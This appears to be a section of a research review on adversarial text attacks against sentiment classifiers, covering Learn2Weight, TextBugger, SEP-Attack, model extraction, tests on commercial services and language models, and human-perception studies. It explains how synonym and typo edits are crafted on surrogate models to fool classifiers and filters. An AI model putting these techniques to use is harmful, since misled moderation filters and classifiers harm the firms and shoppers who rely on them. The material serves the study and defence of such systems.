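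Datta tested the defence on the magazine and baby-product classifiers, each attacked from three categories. The baselines included ordinary adversarial training on the defender's own reviews and defensive distillation, which trains a second classifier on a first one's output probabilities instead of plain labels. Another baseline trained the classifier on all the synthetic domains at once, without the weight-predicting network.

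The table gives averages and ranges over the six pairs. It also shows the two pairs whose attack categories agree in both of Datta's tables.

| Text and defence | Magazine classifier, DVD reviews | Baby-product classifier, magazine reviews | Average of six pairs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, no defence | 0.663 | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.624–0.739 |
| Edited, no defence | 0.366 | 0.401 | 0.374 | 0.343–0.401 |
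| Edited, adversarial training | 0.559 | 0.661 | 0.609 | 0.558–0.661 |
| Edited, defensive distillation | 0.561 | 0.577 | 0.584 | 0.549–0.629 |
| Edited, adversarial training on synthetic domains | 0.637 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.587–0.637 |
| Edited, Learn2Weight | 0.842 | 0.737 | 0.791 | 0.737–0.843 |

Ordinary adversarial training recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost to editing, although Datta had expected it to fail because its examples come from the victim's own domain. Editing had lowered average accuracy from 0.669 to 0.374, and adversarial training raised it to 0.609. Most of the remaining loss was due to domain shift, which adversarial training is not meant to fix.

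Learn2Weight raised accuracy on edited reviews well above the undefended accuracy on unedited ones. The magazine classifier labelled 84.2% of edited DVD reviews correctly with the defence, compared with 66.3% of unedited ones without it. All six results with Learn2Weight are higher than the same classifier's undefended accuracy on unedited reviews from any of the three attack categories. A defence that only undid the edits would restore accuracy to about the unedited level, so Learn2Weight seems to have reduced the effect of domain shift as well.

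Part of the excess could come from the filter that removes reviews the surrogate mislabels. But the filter could explain all of the excess for DVD reviews only if the surrogate mislabelled at least 21% of them and the magazine classifier was wrong about every one of those.

It is unclear how the defence could have learned about DVDs, since its synthetic domains consist entirely of edited magazine reviews. The predicted weight changes must account for most of the benefit, because training on the same synthetic domains without the weight-predicting network gave only 0.613 on average. Training on damaged text may also have taught the classifier to rely on words that indicate sentiment for any product, much as mSDA does.

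Another possibility is that Learn2Weight partly reversed the attack. It trains on reviews edited to mislead the classifier, paired with their original labels, so it could learn to recognise such edits and shift the output towards the opposite label. The undefended classifier mislabelled 62.6% of the edited reviews on average, so swapping all its labels would score 0.626 on them. That is more than adversarial training or distillation scored, but the swapped labels would be useless on ordinary reviews.

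Datta's test with several types of surrogate offers some support for this. When an LSTM crafted the edits, accuracy averaged 0.392 without the defence and 0.822 with it. When logistic regression crafted them, the averages were 0.462 and 0.749. The attack that was weaker against the undefended classifier did more damage to the defended one, as expected if the defence benefits from edits that mislead the victim reliably. The pattern may also have arisen because the defender made the synthetic domains with an LSTM, so edits from another LSTM resembled those domains more closely.

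Measuring the defended classifier's accuracy on unedited DVD reviews and on randomly edited ones would help to settle whether the defence repairs domain shift. High accuracy on both would suggest that it does. Datta states that Learn2Weight does not reduce accuracy on ordinary text, but the main paper gives no figures for this. A firm would need those figures first, because nearly all its reviews come from honest customers.

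### An attacker who knows the defence

In all these tests, the attacker crafts the texts against an ordinary surrogate model and does not adapt them to the defence. The main paper reports no tests with an attacker who knows that the victim uses Learn2Weight.

Such an attacker would not need any more access to the victim, because the method is public and requires only labelled reviews, which the attacker already has. Someone with a set of DVD reviews could train a surrogate, build the synthetic domains, add a weight-predicting network, and edit reviews until this defended surrogate misclassified them. A firm thinking of relying on the defence would need to know whether those edits would also mislead the real defended classifier, which is an open question.

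The weight-predicting network also gives the attacker a new target. Because the weights depend on the text, an edit can succeed by changing the evidence in the review or by making the network predict the wrong weights. If the defence works partly by reversing labels, an attacker might leave the sentiment words alone and add a few edits typical of an attack, so that the classifier overcorrects.

Defensive distillation tends to flatten a classifier's gradients, which hinders an attacker who follows them. This flattening does not hinder a transfer attack, which follows the surrogate's gradients instead.

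Zhang and colleagues' image experiment has the same gap. They retrained CDAN on adversarial pictures crafted with DANN, and its accuracy on them rose from 39.4% to 76.8%. But the DANN surrogate stayed fixed, so the attacker never crafted new pictures in response. The retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 87.7% to 76.8%, a large loss for a firm that seldom faces an attack.

Learn2Weight would also take a lot of computation on a large model, because it predicts a change to every weight for each incoming review. An LSTM with 64 cells that reads embeddings of 100 numbers has about 42,000 weights, while the standard BERT model has about 110 million. A firm could reduce the computation by changing only the last layer. A firm that rents a ready-made classifier or prompts a hosted language model normally cannot change the weights.

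### Simpler measures

Firms can also clean or check the text before classifying it. Spelling correction should undo many of DeepWordBug's edits, because "insightfull" has an obvious correction, but it doesn't reverse synonym substitutions. Pal and Tople describe their attacks as robust to spelling and grammar checks because they use ordinary words and sentences. One attack made a detector label 78% of real news stories as fake just by shortening them. Pal and Tople also report that dropout and adversarial training failed to stop their attacks.

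Checking a text's topic would be more useful against the attack as Datta tested it. A bookshop could train a classifier to recognise book reviews and send everything else to a person. This check needs its own features, because domain-invariant training removes the information it depends on. An attacker who edits real book reviews would pass the check.

Another defence is to use several different models, in the hope that an edit tailored to one will not mislead the rest. But some of the news stories that Yuan and colleagues edited misled all 63 models they tested, so no vote among those models would have caught them. Their attacker had the victims' training data, though, and edits from another domain would probably mislead fewer models at once.

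The choice of starting model may also matter. Electra showed the opposite trend in the Hugging Face study, which suggests that a firm should compare a few public models under attack before fine-tuning one. A firm could also start from a private encoder that attackers can't download, but it would lose much of the saving that makes fine-tuning attractive. An attacker could still build a surrogate from a different encoder.

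## Tests on commercial services and large language models

Most of the models attacked so far were ones that researchers had trained or downloaded themselves. Commercial services are harder to study because their providers keep the architecture and training data secret, but anyone with an account can send them edited reviews. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) sent such reviews to ten sentiment classifiers, including those of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. They also crafted edits on their own models, without querying the services, and tested whether these edits would mislead the services too.

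### TextBugger

The main attack in the study uses queries to the classifier. It submits the sentences of a review one by one to find those that carry the opinion, then removes single words to find which affect the score most. It tries several edits on each important word, such as inserting a space, swapping two letters or substituting a related word, and keeps the one that lowers the score most. In one film review, it put a space into "weak" and look-alike characters into "unfortunately" and "terrible", and Amazon's label changed from negative to positive.

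For the transfer test, Li and colleagues trained three surrogates on film reviews: logistic regression, a convolutional network and an LSTM. They crafted the edits on each surrogate and sent the edited reviews to the services. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for full IMDB reviews and the second is for short extracts from Rotten Tomatoes.

| Service | Accuracy before edits | Success with queries | Success with queries, after spelling correction | Success without queries, by surrogate |
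|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 85.3%, 76.7% | 70.1%, 86.9% | 22.2%, 38.2% | 15.1–27.4%, 21.0–31.3% |
| IBM | 89.6%, 84.0% | 97.1%, 98.8% | 27.1%, 36.3% | 14.5–27.3%, 21.9–25.3% |
| Microsoft | 89.6%, 67.5% | 100%, 96.8% | 32.2%, 30.8% | 24.8–31.4%, 17.7–39.5% |
| Amazon | 75.3%, 73.9% | 100%, 95.7% | 20.8%, 31.1% | 19.0–25.1%, 18.7–29.8% |

The success rate without queries averages 24% across the four services. Li and colleagues don't say whether this test excluded reviews that the service already mislabelled, which matters for Amazon because it got 24.7% of the IMDB reviews wrong before any edits. The figures probably do exclude them, because some of the rates are well below the service's own error rate. Microsoft, for instance, mislabelled 32.5% of the unedited extracts but only 17.7% of those edited on the LSTM.

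The study also tested random edits as a control, but only on the three surrogates. Random edits to 10% of the words succeeded on 0.8% to 2.7% of reviews, while TextBugger edited 4% to 10% of the words and succeeded on 80% to 95%. If the services are about as tolerant of random edits as the surrogates, noise explains little of the 24%. Datta's program could replace up to 40% of the words, so this control does not show how much noise contributed to Datta's results.

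Spelling correction reduced the success of the query attack to between 21% and 38%. It corrected fewer than a tenth of the word substitutions, so an attacker could avoid most of its effect by using only word substitutions. Li and colleagues did not repeat the transfer test with spelling correction.

*ReinforceBug* (2021) criticises TextBugger for changing too much of the text. In its tests, which included emails and tweets, TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words on average, so a reader would have noticed many of its successful attacks. Li and colleagues report changing at most 9% of the words in their tests on sentiment services, and people still gave the original label to 94.9% of a sample of their edited texts.

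The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problems in the next version. The 2018 figures may therefore be poor evidence about the services firms rent now.

### Later tests of commercial services

Several researchers have since attacked the same services, mostly by querying them and using small samples. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses only the labels that Google returns. One of its successful edits changed "strange and beautiful film" to "strange and resplendent film", which Google labelled negative. *Learning to Attack* (2020) allowed at most 300 queries per text against Microsoft's service and a smaller one, Meaning Cloud. Its success rates were low when the query limit was very small.

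Cost also kept the later samples small. *TextHacker* (2022) tested Amazon's service on only 20 IMDB reviews, so one review changes the success rate by five percentage points. *HQA-Attack* (2024) used 100 film-review extracts and 350 queries against Google and Alibaba, and mainly compared how close each method kept the text to the original. *Q-FAKER* (2025) reports that query attacks on laboratory models almost never succeed when the attacker has very few queries, which is the main reason to study transfer.

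An attacker may not need a surrogate. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) made changes to text that a human reader cannot see but that disrupt its conversion into numbers before it reaches the model. The attack required no knowledge of the models and affected 11 of 12 text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, eight of them strongly. Simple input validation prevents it, so an operator should check for such basic weaknesses before paying for a more resistant classifier.

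Liu and colleagues, who presented SEP-Attack in April 2026, ran the most direct retest of TextBugger. Limited to 100 queries per text, TextBugger succeeded on 17.5% of Yelp reviews against Google's service and 56.5% against Alibaba's. The Google rate is far below the 70.1% that Li and colleagues reported on IMDB reviews. This does not show that Google fixed the weakness, because the two tests used different reviews and Li and colleagues report no such limit on queries.

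### How SEP-Attack produces a text

SEP-Attack is a transfer attack that combines four surrogates: RoBERTa, the related model ALBERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. An attacker who cannot query the victim does not know which surrogate resembles it most, so SEP-Attack repeats the attack with four sets of weights, each giving some surrogates more influence than others.

The program first generates many random sets of weights and then looks for four that differ as much as possible. It does this with a determinantal point process, a method that favours varied selections. If each row of a matrix W holds one selected set of weights, the preference for the selection is proportional to

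det(W · Wᵀ)

This determinant is large when the rows point in different directions and close to zero when they are nearly alike. With two surrogates, for example, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 0.64, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give 0.01.

For each set of weights, the program measures how strongly the surrogates together favour the correct label:

δ = Σ wₙ · [pₙ(correct) − pₙ(best wrong label)]

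Here pₙ is the probability that surrogate n assigns to a label, and wₙ is that surrogate's weight. The program removes each word in turn to estimate its importance, then replaces the words, roughly in order of importance, with the synonyms that lower δ most.

Estimates of importance become unreliable as the text changes, so the program first makes more replacements than it will keep. It replaces words until the text's distance from the original, apparently measured as the share of words changed, reaches 0.2. It then restores original words one at a time, each time choosing the one whose return leaves δ lowest, until the distance is below 0.15. This removes edits that turned out to contribute little.

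Ten rounds with each of the four sets of weights produce 40 candidates. To choose among them, the program makes variations of each by swapping a changed word for a close synonym, then selects the ten candidates whose variations have the lowest average δ. The idea is that a text that misleads the surrogates only in one exact wording is unlikely to mislead a different model.

Liu and colleagues tested how much two of these steps contribute, using BERT as the victim. Replacing the varied weights with random ones lowered the success rate on news stories from 58.8% to 57.3%, and skipping the final selection lowered it to 58.4%. For Yelp, they report 99.1% for the full method in this comparison but 93.0% everywhere else. If 93.0% is correct, the varied weights added 3.3 points and the selection 0.3. Most of the attack's success must therefore come from the word search or from having ten attempts.

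The attack also worked on defended models. On IMDB reviews, it succeeded on 85.4% of texts when BERT was adversarially trained and 97.9% with a defence called SHIELD. Both defences did better on news stories, where the attack's success rates were 33.3% and 47.1% respectively.

### Results at Google and Alibaba

Liu and colleagues edited 100 randomly selected Yelp reviews and submitted up to ten versions of each. They compared SEP-Attack with two earlier transfer methods, TextFooler run on several surrogates and Yuan and colleagues' list of replacement rules. They also included four attacks that could send 100 queries per review.

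| Attack | Limit per review | Success at Google | Success at Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | 10 submissions | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| TextFooler on several surrogates | 10 submissions | 16.5% | 18.6% |
| Replacement rules | 10 submissions | 18.6% | 9.8% |
| Four query attacks | 100 queries | 17.5–37.1% | 55.4–59.8% |

SEP-Attack's percentages match 73 of 97 reviews at Google and 59 of 92 at Alibaba. Google had presumably mislabelled another three reviews before any edits, and Alibaba another eight. With so few reviews, the 95% margins of error are about 9 and 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 84% for Google and from 54% to 74% for Alibaba.

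SEP-Attack's lead over the two earlier transfer methods is much too large to be chance. However, it fooled Alibaba's classifier on only four more reviews than the best query attack did, which is no real evidence that it is stronger.

The tests include no random-edit control. The low success rates of the earlier methods suggest that replacing words with synonyms is not enough by itself to fool the classifiers, but those methods may have changed fewer words or produced fewer distinct versions. A suitable control would create ten versions of each review, each with as many random synonym swaps as SEP-Attack made.

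### Surrogates that already know Yelp

Liu and colleagues do not explicitly state what they trained the surrogates on, but they list separate accuracies for each dataset, ranging from 92.0% to 95.7% on Yelp. The surrogates used to edit Yelp reviews were therefore probably trained on other Yelp reviews.

Nobody outside Google and Alibaba knows whether those services were trained on similar text. But the surrogates and the edited reviews came from the same source, so the test was not cross-domain from the attacker's side. It resembles an attack by a seller who copies public reviews from the site they want to mislead, and the 75.3% figure cannot be used as an estimate for an attacker with data from elsewhere.

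TextBugger's transfer test also stayed within a single domain, since it trained its surrogates on film reviews and attacked film reviews. A researcher could measure how much the attacker's domain matters by training the four surrogates on Amazon product reviews, editing the same 100 Yelp reviews, and comparing the success rates. Guzmán and Yaacoub's results suggest that the rate would drop considerably, but those results come from attacks on a single downloaded classifier, and a service trained on many kinds of text might respond differently.

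### One submission instead of ten

SEP-Attack counts as successful on a review if any of its ten versions misleads the service. Someone who posts a review on a shopping site usually gets one attempt, so the success rate of a single version is more relevant. Liu and colleagues do not report that rate, but the ten-version rate bounds it.

If exactly one of the ten versions worked for every review that the attack misled, a version picked at random would succeed in 75.3% / 10, or about 7.5% of cases. If all ten worked every time, it would succeed in 75.3%. The average for Google must lie between these two figures. If each version had the same independent chance p, then

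1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.753

which gives p = 0.13. The same calculation for Alibaba gives limits of 6.4% and 64.1%, and about 10% under independence.

In reality, versions of one review probably share many replacements, and some reviews are easier to flip than others. Both factors concentrate successes in certain reviews, so the single-version rate must be higher than 13% to produce the same ten-version rate. The true single-version rate for Google is therefore probably above 13%, though the published results do not show how far above.

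An attacker would submit the version the program ranks highest, which should do at least slightly better than a random one. But ranking added little in the BERT test, so the gain may be small.

At a 13% success rate, someone who edits 20 negative reviews and submits each once would get two or three past the classifier. TextBugger's one-shot transfer rates at Google were between 15% and 31%, so the new attack is not necessarily stronger per submission. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and edits and tested the service about eight years apart.

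The success rates are also accurate only if the original label is still right after the edits, and Liu and colleagues report no check of this with human readers. One of their printed examples, crafted against BERT, changes a restaurant's "great" pho to "whopping" pho. In another, a film's "good performances" become "adequate performances". A reader could reasonably find the edited versions less favourable. If that happened often, some of the counted successes would be cases where the classifier responded correctly to weaker praise.

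### Language models as victims

Providers are replacing dedicated classifiers with large language models in their catalogues, so it matters whether the same texts mislead these models too. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which correctly labelled between 93.6% and 95.0% of unedited Yelp reviews. SEP-Attack succeeded on 65.0% of reviews with Llama, 72.9% with Mistral and 64.4% with GPT-3.5, compared with 9% to 22% for the earlier transfer methods.

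These rates also seem to count an attack as successful if any of ten versions of a review works. If the versions were independent, each would succeed 10% to 12% of the time. Because a language model's answers can vary, ten attempts give it ten chances to make a mistake unrelated to the edits. Submitting each unedited review ten times would show how often this happens.

When the models sorted news stories into four topics, the attacks succeeded only 32% to 42% of the time. Synonyms may be more effective against sentiment classifiers because a slightly weaker word expresses a weaker opinion, whereas a news story usually contains many words that identify its topic.

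All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were small even then. As of October 2026, no published test of sentiment transfer attacks appears to cover that year's leading models. The newest victim with published results seems to be GPT-4.1, from 2025. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* reports an attack on it in which the attacker first obtained 50 labels from the model.

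Other evidence on newer models is mixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes recent language models as robust to the simple character edits that fooled early sentiment systems. That would weaken much of TextBugger's approach, but the claim does not cover synonyms. *TF-Attack* (2024) reports that its edited IMDB reviews also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on models they were not tailored to. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested a commercial model built for quick decisions rather than specifically for sentiment, and found that suffixes from one text dataset changed the model's decision on an average of 18% of documents in other datasets.

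A stronger language model will probably understand "resplendent film" as praise, so newer models should resist attacks that depend on unusual synonyms better than the three models Liu and colleagues tested. This is a guess until someone repeats the test on them. A firm that prompts a small, cheap model to label millions of reviews may get less protection than the results of a provider's best model suggest.

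### Copying the service first

An attacker who can query the victim classifier can train a surrogate on its answers, a method called model extraction. He, Lyu and colleagues (*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, 2021) tested this on two sentiment classifiers, one trained on 22,142 Trustpilot reviews and the other on 520,000 Yelp reviews. They sent Amazon reviews to each classifier, collected the scores, and trained a new BERT model to reproduce them. They then used the copy's gradients to find influential words and added typos to those words.

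Copies trained on Amazon reviews were nearly as accurate as the victims, although the reviews came from a different source than the victims' training data. With as many queries as the victim had training texts, the Trustpilot copy reached 85.3% accuracy against the victim's 85.5%, and the Yelp copy reached 94.1% against 95.6%. Even news articles produced copies with accuracies of 84.2% and 91.1%. A cross-domain attacker normally has to learn from outside labels how people express praise in another domain, but in extraction the victim supplies the labels, so the copy learns how the victim classifies unfamiliar text.

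At Google's prices of the time, He and colleagues estimated that the queries would cost $22.10 for the Trustpilot classifier and $520 for the Yelp classifier. At IBM's prices, the costs would be three times as high. Both victims were BERT models that they had fine-tuned themselves, not paid services, so the test involved no query limits or monitoring. The copy also started from the same public model as the victim.

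The Trustpilot classifier mislabelled 48.6% of the edited texts, and the Yelp classifier mislabelled 35.5%. Some of the Trustpilot errors may not be due to the attack, because that classifier already mislabelled 14.5% of ordinary reviews. With five times as many queries, the Yelp rate rose to 43.3%, but the Trustpilot rate fell slightly to 47.3%.

He and colleagues compare these results with three attacks that do not use gradients, including TextBugger and TextFooler, which misled the victims in 16% to 28% of cases. They conclude that the copy makes attacks transfer better. But they also list these three attacks' results separately for each number of queries used to build the copy, so these attacks seem to have used the copy too. If so, the comparison shows the advantage of gradients and of a particular set of typing errors, not of extraction. One could test the effect of extraction by crafting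 the same kind of edits on the copy and on a surrogate trained on Amazon star ratings.

Attacks succeed less often when the attacker's guess about the victim's design is imperfect. In a test on news topics, attacks developed on a copy based on the standard BERT model succeeded against a standard BERT victim in 47.5% of cases and against a larger BERT victim in 42.7%. The test did not include victims as different from the copy as a large language model would be.

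Another experiment tested whether an operator could interfere with the attack by changing the scores it returns. The table shows how this affected the victim's accuracy, the copy's accuracy and the share of edited texts that misled the victim.

| Change to the output | Trustpilot: victim, copy | Trustpilot: misled | Yelp: victim, copy | Yelp: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5%, 85.3% | 48.6% | 95.6%, 94.1% | 35.5% |
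| Labels only | 85.5%, 84.6% | 40.2% | 95.6%, 93.7% | 21.6% |
| Smoother scores | 85.5%, 85.3% | 58.7% | 95.6%, 94.5% | 36.1% |
| Moderate noise | 85.4%, 85.1% | 49.7% | 95.5%, 93.7% | 25.4% |
| Heavy noise | 63.2%, 82.7% | 28.3% | 87.8%, 92.5% | 16.6% |

Returning only labels was the best of these measures for a working service, because it reduced the attack's success on both datasets without affecting the service's accuracy. It did not prevent extraction, since the copies remained almost as accurate as before. Heavy noise protected better but made the Trustpilot classifier useless, and the copy became far more accurate than the service it imitated. The copy evidently recovered much of the original pattern by averaging over thousands of noisy answers.

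Extraction matters most for a firm that has built its own classifier and lets outsiders see its output. An attacker can rent a standard service instead of copying it, and can't copy a firm's private classifier without seeing the labels it produces.

### Estimating a system's exposure

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that an operator cannot feasibly test every surrogate an attacker might build. They propose testing with a deliberately varied selection, in which some surrogates closely resemble the deployed model and others differ from it. They recommend more than two surrogates, with at least one of each kind, and suggest that five or more would give better coverage. The operator would then use regression to estimate the risk from the results.

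Their measure of resemblance is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The operator feeds the same texts to both models and records how each represents them internally. For each model, it builds a table of how similar every text is to every other. CKA compares the two tables:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

K and L are the tables, and HSIC is a statistic that grows as their patterns become more dependent on each other. A CKA near 1 means the models group the texts in much the same way, and a CKA of 0 means their groupings are unrelated.

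Cox and Bunzel suggest treating a surrogate as similar if its CKA score is above about 0.55 and dissimilar if it is below about 0.35. These thresholds come from image networks, most of which scored between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other. Text classifiers that all descend from BERT might score much higher, so an operator would have to find its own thresholds. The proposal also includes no experiments, and CKA may not show whether word swaps will transfer, since two models can group reviews alike and still rely on different words.

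A bookshop testing its own classifier might reasonably include one surrogate trained on public book reviews, one on film reviews and one on tweets. It would use each surrogate to edit real book reviews, then submit the edited reviews to its classifier. It should include a random-edit control, have people check the labels of a sample, and report success both for a single submission and for the largest number of submissions a real attacker could send unnoticed.

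The bookshop would need a larger sample than the published tests used. Measuring a single-submission rate of about 13% to within three percentage points would require roughly 480 reviews. With 97 reviews, the margin of error would be almost seven points, too wide to distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 18%.

A firm that rents its classifier cannot calculate CKA, because the provider does not reveal the model's internal representations. It can still submit the edited reviews and count the errors, and should repeat the test when the provider replaces the model. The result applies only to the attacks the firm tried. For example, testing Google's service in early 2026 with only the two older transfer methods would have shown a success rate below 20%, although SEP-Attack reached 75.3% on the same reviews.

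## Incentives, incidents and human readers in real use

An adversarial example helps only someone who wants a classifier to label a text differently from how people read it. Most people with a reason to influence a sentiment classifier don't need this mismatch. A firm that wants to lower a rival's brand score can post a plainly negative review, which the classifier will probably label correctly.

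### Who gains from a misread text

The table compares four aims an attacker might have.

| Aim | What the classifier must conclude | What people must read | A simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a rival's brand score | Negative | Anything | Post a plainly negative review |
| Get a faster reply to a complaint | Strongly negative | A complaint | Write more angrily |
| Get a hostile review past a filter | Positive or neutral | Criticism | Try different wordings until one appears |
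| Make a trading program sell | Negative | Nothing alarming | Publish false bad news |

A single misclassified message can be enough for an attacker when a system acts on individual labels. But a customer with a complaint usually wants the router to recognise it, so an adversarial edit would help only if the customer also wanted the message to seem polite to the staff who read it later.

Attackers have a better motive when the classifier is used as a filter. Suppose a shopping site holds back strongly negative reviews until a moderator has checked them. A competitor who wants shoppers to see a harsh review of a product without delay must write one that the classifier labels positive but shoppers still understand as criticism. Datta's physician has a similar motive, because the insurer's staff may later read the patient's history and must find it accurate.

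The competitor can also see whether the review appears on the site, so they can try one wording after another. A surrogate would therefore only reduce the number of attempts.

### Flipping 20 reviews out of 2,000

Suppose 1,400 of a brand's 2,000 reviews are positive, or 70%. Flipping the labels of 20 positive reviews would lower the share to 69%, a change few brand managers would act on. An attacker normally can't edit other people's reviews and has to add new ones. Adding 29 plainly negative reviews would have the same effect, since 1,400 / 2,029 = 0.690.

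Adversarial reviews could have the opposite effect. Suppose the attacker posts 100 favourable reviews, edited to make the classifier label them negative, and 13% succeed, the rough rate estimated earlier for a single SEP-Attack submission to Google. The classifier would count 13 as negative and 87 as positive, and the positive share would rise to 1,487 / 2,100, or 70.8%. The attack would lower the score only if more than 30% of the edited reviews succeeded, because 30% of the existing reviews are negative.

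An ordinary fake review also influences shoppers, while an adversarial one gives them the same impression as the original text. Ordinary fake reviews cost little to write, and *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes fabricated content as essentially free to produce at scale. A site may detect and delete fake reviews, but an adversarial review from someone who never bought the product has to pass the same checks. An ordinary fake review is therefore the better choice for anyone trying to change an average.

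### Incident records

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in text, images or any other medium. They presented this result in February 2023, so it does not cover systems deployed since.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because a successful attack on a sentiment classifier could easily go unnoticed. A classifier with 90% accuracy makes about 200 errors on 2,000 reviews, and chance alone would often move that number by as much as 27, so another 20 errors from an attack would not stand out. An employee who saw one of the attacker's edited reviews would probably take it for clumsy writing, and a firm that discovered an attack would have little reason to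 publicise it.

Firms may also miss attacks on their machine-learning systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), which drew on interviews with 28 organisations, concluded that practitioners lacked the tools to detect such attacks or respond to them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to prove a negative and that real attackers may use gradients after all.

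The researchers obtained better evidence from a cybersecurity company's phishing detector, because experts there check by hand the web pages it is uncertain about. In July 2022 alone, there were about 9,000 such pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. The detector's main difficulty was unfamiliar input, as with domain shift.

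The same researchers analysed a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last team to submit, while the third-placed team was the first. An attack that uses few queries can therefore still take a lot of human work.

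A fluent speaker could attack a sentiment classifier with sarcasm. "Wonderful, a pram that folds itself up with the baby inside" is plainly a complaint, but a simple classifier might give too much weight to "wonderful". Writing such a sentence requires no surrogate model or labelled data.

Attackers also have to get past the rest of the system. Facebook's spam filter, another case Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries, and few items reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The filter can also delay its response, so an attacker may not know which action caused it. Even an attack that makes no queries could trigger the early layers if it posts many near-identical reviews in a short time.

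Research on attacks seldom considers how much money or effort they take. One review covered 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences held between 2019 and 2021, of which 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort. For a transfer attack, that effort would include collecting reviews, training surrogates and checking that the edited text still makes sense.

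### What practitioners have encountered

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, said they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. When asked to describe what had happened, only five gave an account of an attack on machine learning itself:

- Three described evasion, in which someone changes the input to a trained model. One case involved job applicants who used spam to improve their chances. The other two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.
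- Two described poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data. In one of these cases, workers who felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

The other 19 either gave too little detail or described data breaches or ordinary security problems such as hijacked computing power. None of the reported descriptions is about a sentiment classifier.

The closest account came from a participant answering a different question. Users of that participant's service had tested comments to learn what triggered its abuse and spam filters, and had shared what they learned. They experimented by hand on the real filter, so they did not need a surrogate.

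The survey cannot measure how common attacks on sentiment classifiers are. Its participants came from the researchers' own contacts and from online communities, and the results do not show how many of them ran such a classifier. Only 6.5%, about nine people, worked in marketing, where sentiment analysis is common.

When asked why they dismissed evasion, eleven participants said an attacker could not reach the input data, ten said the threat did not fit their use of the model, and seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. The first reason does not apply to a review classifier, because anyone who can post a review controls some of its input. The doubt about motive is harder to dismiss for systems that only calculate averages.

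### Whether edited text still says the same thing

An attacker who needs people and machines to disagree about a text has to preserve its meaning for human readers. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether attacks do this, using 378 adults and more than 3,000 texts. They used nine word-replacement attacks against classifiers of film and Yelp reviews. Every edited text had misled its classifier, and none was longer than 50 words.

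Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of unedited texts and 71.9% of edited ones, so they were about 81% as likely to recognise the original sentiment after editing (71.9 / 88.8). As a rough correction, about a fifth of the attacks' successes against the classifiers should not count, because those edits also changed what readers understood.

The correction varies greatly between attacks:

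| Attack | Edited texts given the original label | Share of the rate for unedited texts |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 99% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 98% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 97% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 95% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 84% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 80% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 72% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 62% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 62% |

Counting only the edited texts that keep their original label can change which attack looks strongest. In Guzmán and Yaacoub's test with an IMDB surrogate, BAE removed 29.6% of the Rotten Tomatoes classifier's accuracy and TextFooler removed 24.0%. If the texts edited by each attack kept their original label as often as those in the human study, the corrected losses would be about 18% for BAE and 23% for TextFooler.

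The edits that transfer best may be those that actually change the opinion, as with Yuan and colleagues' swap of "average" for "mediocre". If so, transfer attacks may need a larger correction than direct ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test this.

A smaller study, *Double Perturbation* (2021), is consistent with this. It reports on 100 texts for which swapping in a synonym changed a model's output. Annotators gave the same sentiment label before and after the swap for 71% of these texts, compared with 85% of the texts the researchers had started from. Li and colleagues' higher figure of 94.9% for TextBugger, whose edits include misspellings, suggests that people can often recognise the original word behind a typo.

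### Stricter rules for meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate whether the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of another attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers required. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike".

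They then gave TextFooler stricter rules. It could replace a word only with a very close synonym, had to keep the whole sentence very similar to the original, and could not add errors that a grammar checker would detect. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, but the attack's success against BERT collapsed.

| Reviews | Success with the original rules | Success with stricter rules | With stricter rules except the one on synonyms |
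|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes extracts | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |

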